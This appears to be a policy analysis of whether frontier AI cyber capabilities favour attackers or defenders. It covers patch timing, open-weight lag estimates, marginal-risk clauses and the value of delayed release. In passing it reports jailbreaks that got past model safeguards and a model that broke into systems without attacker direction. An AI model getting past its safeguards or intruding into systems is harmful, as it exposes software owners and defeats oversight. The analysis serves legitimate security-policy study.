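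But a patch can attract attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that attacks rose sharply after a maker patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. This matches the hospital example, in which a patch helps most when attackers already know the flaw.

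Publishing a working exploit seems to be worse for defenders than publishing only the flaw. According to the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, organisations took about 10 days longer on average to fix flaws when the exploit came out before the patch. Flaws with published exploit code also saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as other exploited flaws. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* notes that published code also helps security companies recognise attacks, so part of that difference may come from better detection. People may also be more likely to publish exploits for flaws that attackers already want to use.

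These results count against the idea that giving everyone better attack tools will by itself make defenders act faster. They are less informative about AI models, because a published exploit is only an attack tool, while a model that writes exploits can also write patches. That ability helps defenders only until the patch has to be installed.

### Forecasts and reports from 2025 and early 2026

Most researchers who studied the question before the autumn of 2026 expected defenders to face a difficult period first. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research papers, benchmarks and real incidents for each step of attack and defence, and sorted AI's effect on each step into four levels, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. It concluded that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, and that defenders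 could gain the advantage later if they tested systems better and designed them to be secure from the start. AI had become better at detecting threats, but few defenders used it to sort and repair vulnerabilities, which are among the slow steps in patching.

CNAS, by contrast, judged in September 2025 that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them do more work and respond to attacks as they happened. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS was describing AI in general, including older systems that need little computing power, while Guo and colleagues were concerned with large models and the agents built on them. CNAS also thought the advantage might not last. It worried about the cost of computing, the automation of whole attacks, and the unreliability of AI, which would hurt careful defenders more than attackers who don't mind collateral damage.

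The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, left it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

Evidence from actual attacks was mixed. Guo and colleagues cite reports that social engineering rose by 135 per cent and voice phishing by 260 per cent after ChatGPT came into use, though AI may not have caused the whole rise. They found that AI-driven attacks on software were still mostly confined to research. Anthropic's later threat reports showed criminals using AI throughout their operations, mainly to do familiar things faster.

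Attackers also left many known flaws unused. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* compares about 4,000 vulnerabilities rated critical in 2025 with the roughly 240 that CISA added that year to its list of flaws known to be under attack. The comparison is rough because CISA's list can include older or less severe flaws. But if attackers passed over most critical flaws because they lacked time to write exploits, AI could let them use many more even if no one discovered new ones.

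### The flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, developers disclosed so many severe flaws in widely used software that some people called it "Black October". Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists eight cases from about a week, including one in which someone posted Linux vulnerabilities in the wrong group chat. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise and as part of an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities.

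The disclosure of a flaw may be good news if it means that a defender found the flaw first. One of the two maximum-severity flaws that GitLab patched in October affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*. Every company that installed the fix removed a flaw it had probably been exposed to for a long time. But customers who had just installed GitLab's 12 October fixes had to update again because those fixes did not cover the second flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026).

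Some of the disclosures did lead to attacks. The most prominent, PHP2Shell, was a pair of flaws that let attackers remotely run commands on servers using PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. Details leaked early, and the PHP project scheduled emergency fixes, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, writes that several security companies saw attackers trying the flaws before patches were available. Even an organisation that installed every update within an hour would therefore have had some exposure.

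Attackers then moved on to products that contain PHP. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports active attacks on the administrator pages of Palo Alto Networks security devices. Attackers could reach these pages because the owners had left them open to the internet, which is one of the old weaknesses on Saxe's list.

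The attack on Alpine Linux, an operating system project, shows how a defender can patch and still be vulnerable. Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*, reports that hackers used the other GitLab flaw against the project's server. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) more cautiously describes an attempt. Alpine's staff rebuilt the server and found that upgrading GitLab had not closed the flaw, which remained in their copy of Ruby, the language GitLab is written in. A survey of installed GitLab updates would have recorded this server as safe.

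There is much less evidence of losses. Lambert gives no measured losses from the PHP or GitLab flaws. Lambert mentions the suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance at the end of the month, but does not link it to these flaws and adds that the crypto industry has always suffered many hacks. The emergency also strained the specialists who respond to attacks, which is a real drawback, though Lambert takes it as a sign that the system was working.

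A few weeks before the wave, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. At the end of October, Lambert largely stood by this, but was somewhat nervous and less confident in the word "fine". Two weeks without a measured disaster is weak evidence for either side, because companies often discover thefts months later and some never report them. A better test would be to compare insurance claims, ransom payments and hospital outages over the following quarters with those of earlier years.

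The wave of disclosures doesn't show who gained first either. Disclosures rise whenever defenders search harder, whether before or after the turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The share of flaws that attackers use before a patch exists would be more informative. PHP2Shell counts towards that share, though probably because of the leak rather than an attacker's own search.

### OpenAI's "defender's window"

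OpenAI argues that defenders currently have a head start and should hurry to use it. It defines the "defender's window" as the lead that the best models, which trusted defenders can use, have over open-weight models, which anyone can use. In summer 2026, Brockman put that lead at only a few months. OpenAI adds that defenders can give a model direct access to their own code, an advantage Saxe also stresses.

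OpenAI has backed the argument by committing $1 billion in subsidised access to its models, training and technical help. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced the commitment shortly after more than 150 organisations joined OpenAI's call for collective action. The company would gain customers if defenders followed its advice, which includes applying to its cyber programme, although Brockman says competitors' tools would also work.

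The definition compares models with models, but protection depends on whether defenders finish repairs before the lead runs out. If the lead is four months, a browser maker that finds a flaw, patches it in two weeks and updates its users automatically in a few days has plenty of time. A water utility that can stop its control system for maintenance only once a year may not finish in time. Some attackers also don't have to wait for open weights, because they work for a government with its own models or can get past the safeguards on a commercial one. Models can also break into systems without being under any attacker's control, as happened at Hugging Face.

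OpenAI's descriptions of the window are hard to test because none gives a date or measurement that would show it had closed. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 10 August 2026) refers to "a narrowing window to prepare", Brockman calls the window open, and the later title describes it as closing.

To test whether defenders gain before attackers do, researchers could take a few hundred flaws that defenders found with restricted models and record two dates for each: the day half of the affected machines had the patch, and the day a freely available model could find and exploit the flaw without hints. If the model could exploit most of the flaws before half of the machines were patched, the defenders' head start would have been too short for many owners. The test would have to use the unpatched code and a model whose training data did not include the published fix,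 because otherwise the model might only be reproducing that information.

Researchers should report separately for each kind of machine whether defenders are ahead of attackers. On the same day, defenders could be ahead on browsers but not on hospital equipment. They could also regain a lost lead through a new restricted model, so a single end date for the lead would be misleading.

### Machines that nobody can patch in time

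People whose browser or phone downloads patches overnight are exposed only briefly after a release. Large technology companies are in a similar position with the services they run, because they can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix themselves.

Murphy and Stone call the other extreme "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. In the British survey they cite, only 40 per cent of businesses used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, and only 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. Like Zhuo and colleagues, Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of skilled attackers protected most targets. They think the neglect was partly rational while that protection lasted, but they expect AI to end the protection before these organizations change their habits,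 since companies tend to raise security spending only after they have been attacked.

Some machines go unpatched for reasons other than neglect. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* points out that many connected devices and industrial systems rarely receive updates, and some older ones cannot accept them. Updates can also cause harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. So a hospital has good reason to test a patch before installing it on a machine that keeps patients alive.

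In the extended version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a device that never receives patches has a q of zero. Attackers can keep using every flaw they find, no matter how many flaws defenders find. Better flaw discovery can't help the device's owner, but other defences can. OpenAI's open letter recommends "compensating controls" where patching would disrupt an essential service. The hospital could put an old scanner on a separate network, allow only two named computers to connect to it, and use software to monitor for unusual traffic. AI can help with the monitoring, where CNAS thought it had helped defenders most. But someone still has to rearrange the network, and many of these organisations have nobody to do it and no direct access to the restricted models.

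This affects what a delay in general release can achieve. For browser users, a few months may be enough to fix most of the flaws that a new model would expose. A six-month delay prevents harm to the hospital if it uses the time to isolate its scanner, but if nobody pays for that work, the hospital faces the same attack six months later.

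## What attackers would have had anyway

Holding back a model prevents attacks only while attackers have no comparable alternative. If criminals can download a similar model elsewhere, the marginal risk of releasing this one is low, even if the total harm from its misuse would look alarming compared with a world without AI.

### Discounting both sides

The same reasoning applies to defenders. A maintainer who already has a good model for finding flaws gains little from a second one. Let a be the share of attacker uplift that attackers could get elsewhere, and d the share of defender benefit that defenders could get elsewhere. With U and B as before, general release adds a net benefit of

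(1 − d)B − (1 − a)U

In the earlier invented example, the harm (U) was $40 million a year and the benefit (B) was $30 million, so general release did a net harm of $10 million. Suppose a rival's model already gives both attackers and defenders 90 per cent of what this one would. The release then adds only $4 million of harm and $3 million of benefit, a net harm of $1 million. A company that discounted only the harm would report a net benefit of $26 million ($30 million minus $4 million), while a critic who discounted only the benefit would report a net harm of $37 million ($40 million minus $3 million).

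If a and d are equal, the rival's model makes the net effect smaller without changing its sign. "Attackers have it anyway" is then a reason to think the decision matters less. The argument favours release only if attackers can replace the model more easily than defenders can.

In April 2026, the largest software makers had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and criminals did not, so general release would have helped attackers a lot without giving those companies anything new. In other cases defenders have fewer alternatives than attackers, for instance because they lack the hardware to run an open-weight model or their employer forbids it. Hugging Face had neither problem with GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions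 more, a claim Papadatos of SaferAI calls overstated. If Delangue is right, defenders already have much of what they need, and a further release from a closed developer would help them less.

### OpenAI's marginal risk clause

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI considers what to do if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. Such a release could raise the risk to everyone and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on three conditions:

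- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this provision. The danger is that each developer treats the others' releases as the baseline, so protection only gets weaker. Anterola and colleagues say that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, others feel pushed to match it instead of keeping stricter safeguards.

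Under the third condition, safeguards would fall only to just above the level of the weakest developer's. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of misuse and a rival's stop 80 per cent. OpenAI and any other company with the same rule could go down to 81 per cent, but the rival could not use the rule because no developer has weaker safeguards.

But a developer that follows no such rule can set that floor as low as it likes. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong exploit-writing skills. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but regardless of their results, anyone can strip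 the safeguards from open weights. It is easy to be "more protective" than GLM-5.3, so if OpenAI ever cited that model, the first condition would be the only obstacle to a large reduction.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges safeguards, and the framework attaches none of the three conditions to that judgment. The baseline could then rise with each more capable release. In an invented example, two companies take turns releasing models, and each release adds $5 million a year to the harm that the previous one made possible. After eight releases the added harm is $40 million a year, though each company can truthfully say that its latest model added only $5 million.

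Comparing each release with a fixed baseline would show the total harm AI has added. OpenAI uses such a baseline when it chooses which dangers to track. A danger has to be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold and Anterola and colleagues' estimates also use a world without AI as the baseline. A company could publish both the harm added since the last release by a rival and the harm added since 2021. As a different precaution, Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve decisions that depend heavily on marginal risk.

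### The spring 2026 range results

How much weight marginal risk deserves depends on how fast capability spreads. Some of the best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its range "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) says that about three weeks later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10.

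AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, gives newer figures of 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. That version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had solved before. A developer can therefore advance the frontier without announcing a new model.

Ten runs are too few to rank the two models. If both had a 45 per cent chance of success on each run, they would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the results show that a second company had reached roughly the same level within weeks. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics used the similarity between the models to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

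Neither conclusion follows directly. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so criminals who wanted its full ability had to get past OpenAI's safeguards. A rival's guarded model raises *a* only by as much as attackers can extract from it, whereas an open-weight model can raise *a* almost to 1.

### The lag to open weights

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between a closed model and the first open-weight model that performs as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber skill to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a combined index of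 cyber tests. The most recent estimate, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

| Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6, on short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5, on cyber ranges | just under 7 months | AISI |
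| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The closed frontier, on a combined index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Mythos 5, on three new ranges | about 5 months | AISI |

These estimates agree surprisingly well for such different tests, but they depend partly on what the testers measure. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at writing exploits. Results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, also varied by test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it could solve tasks from a suite on which every model scored zero at the end of 2025 and closed models first succeeded in early 2026. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary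 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models. On the 32-step range, according to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, explain mathematically why the choice of measure matters. Let P(C) be a model's score when its developer trains it with effective computing power C, which includes improvements in chips and methods. Starting from the same C₀, a rich developer's computing power grows by a factor b each year and a poorer one's by a smaller factor a′, both above 1. If the score has a maximum, then over time t

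P(bᵗC₀) − P(a′ᵗC₀) → 0

When scores are capped at 100 per cent, the poorer developer eventually catches up with the richer one, but the richer developer may stay ahead forever on a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete.

Both kinds of measure matter in security. Breaking into a small clinic that runs old software is a limited task, so once an open-weight model can do it reliably and cheaply, a better closed model adds little uplift there. But defenders keep improving hardened browsers and well-run company networks by repairing them, so attackers may keep benefiting from the newest model against those targets.

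The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. In February, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open model can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, and if progress has become faster, the same lag now means a larger difference. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which AISI had already seen both Astra models solve.

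Attackers may accept a less capable model if it is cheap and nobody is monitoring how they use it. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. Low prices also help defenders, so they raise d as well as a.

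### What the surrounding software contributes

Anyone who compares only models can misjudge what attackers already have. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that offensive ability belongs to a model together with the software around it, which gives it tools, organises its work and checks its results. In their experiment, a very small public model found planted flaws when it had hand-built supporting software, and few or none without it. They also cite research in which the same model performed far better or worse depending on the software around it.

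The paper concludes that restricting access to a model is necessary but not sufficient, because attackers can still improve the software around models they already have. The experiment used one prepared target, so it provides little evidence of how far a small model would get against a hardened system.

The finding also weakens some claims that a capability is already public. When experts show that a small open model can find the same flaw as a restricted one, the result may depend largely on the experts' software. A criminal without that software has less capability than the demonstration suggests. A fair comparison would use equivalent software and the same amount of human help for both models.

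A dispute of this kind arose over the American export control directive that suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Riegler and colleagues recount that Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. There was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak had added.

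Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time, with equivalent supporting software and no extra expert help. The scale therefore applies marginal risk reasoning with an explicit baseline. Measuring safeguards also requires care, because Riegler and colleagues found that an automated judge often counted refusals as successful attacks. OpenAI could make the same mistake when checking whether a rival's safeguards are weaker than its own.

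### How long a delay has to last

Some people conclude that restricting closed models is futile because open-weight models are advancing so quickly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can still confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. SC Magazine UK quotes Dennison, whose company has access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted programmes, as calling it a misconception that restricting access contains the broader risk.

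Supporters of restriction mostly accept that the capability will spread. In April, the security executive Alex Stamos told Platformer (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*) that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs, and called Project Glasswing "really necessary" for that reason. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Supporters and opponents of restriction therefore disagree more about whether a few months' delay is worthwhile than about the forecast.

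Suppose a company gives a model to vetted defenders and withholds it from everyone else for L months, after which attackers have an equivalent. Compared with immediate general release, the value of waiting is roughly

V = L(u − b) + G − K

where u is the harm attackers would have added each month, b is the monthly benefit lost by defenders outside the programme, G is the later harm avoided because defenders finished repairs in time, and K is the cost of running the programme. Take invented values of $3 million for u, $2 million for b and $4 million for K, and let G be $10 million if defenders have at least three months and zero otherwise. A one-month delay then loses $3 million, while a five-month delay gains $11 million.

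If b is larger than u, only the repairs justify waiting. With u at $2 million and b at $3 million, a three-month delay gains $3 million, but a seven-month delay loses $1 million. A company in that position should widen access as soon as the repairs are finished, even if open-weight models are still behind.

In the earlier hospital example, patching and installation took 40 days with AI, so a lag shorter than about six weeks would support the futility claim even for owners like the hospital. The current lag of 4 to 7 months supports delay for browsers, cloud services and other software whose owners install patches within a few weeks. For a water utility that stops its control system once a year, the lag would need to be more than 12 months for delay to help.

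The lag also shrinks while a company prepares its release. A developer whose model leads the field may have the full 4 to 7 months, but one whose model matches what rivals released five months ago may have a few weeks at most. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, but the weights were public within about a month. That was long enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but not for most owners to install the patches.

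Lambert offers the best evidence that the danger was overstated. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Lambert argues that GLM-5.3 crossed the same capability threshold, yet there was little public sign of change more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert bases the "more or less fine" verdict on a leak in April on this comparison.

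But GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, and Glasswing partners had used that time to find flaws and start repairs. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of those repairs began. We would expect a quiet September if the capability was never that dangerous, but also if the delay worked. Comparing attacks on software the partners had searched with attacks on similar software they had not searched would help separate the two explanations.

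The answer can also differ between abilities of the same model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing, could attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes Mozilla, its maker, had published but not yet shipped to users. Withholding a newer model would hardly slow that kind of attack, and would deprive defenders outside the access programmes of its help. By early December 2026, however, no open-weight model had matched Astra's ability to break into well-secured networks, so restricting Astra could still give defenders some extra months.
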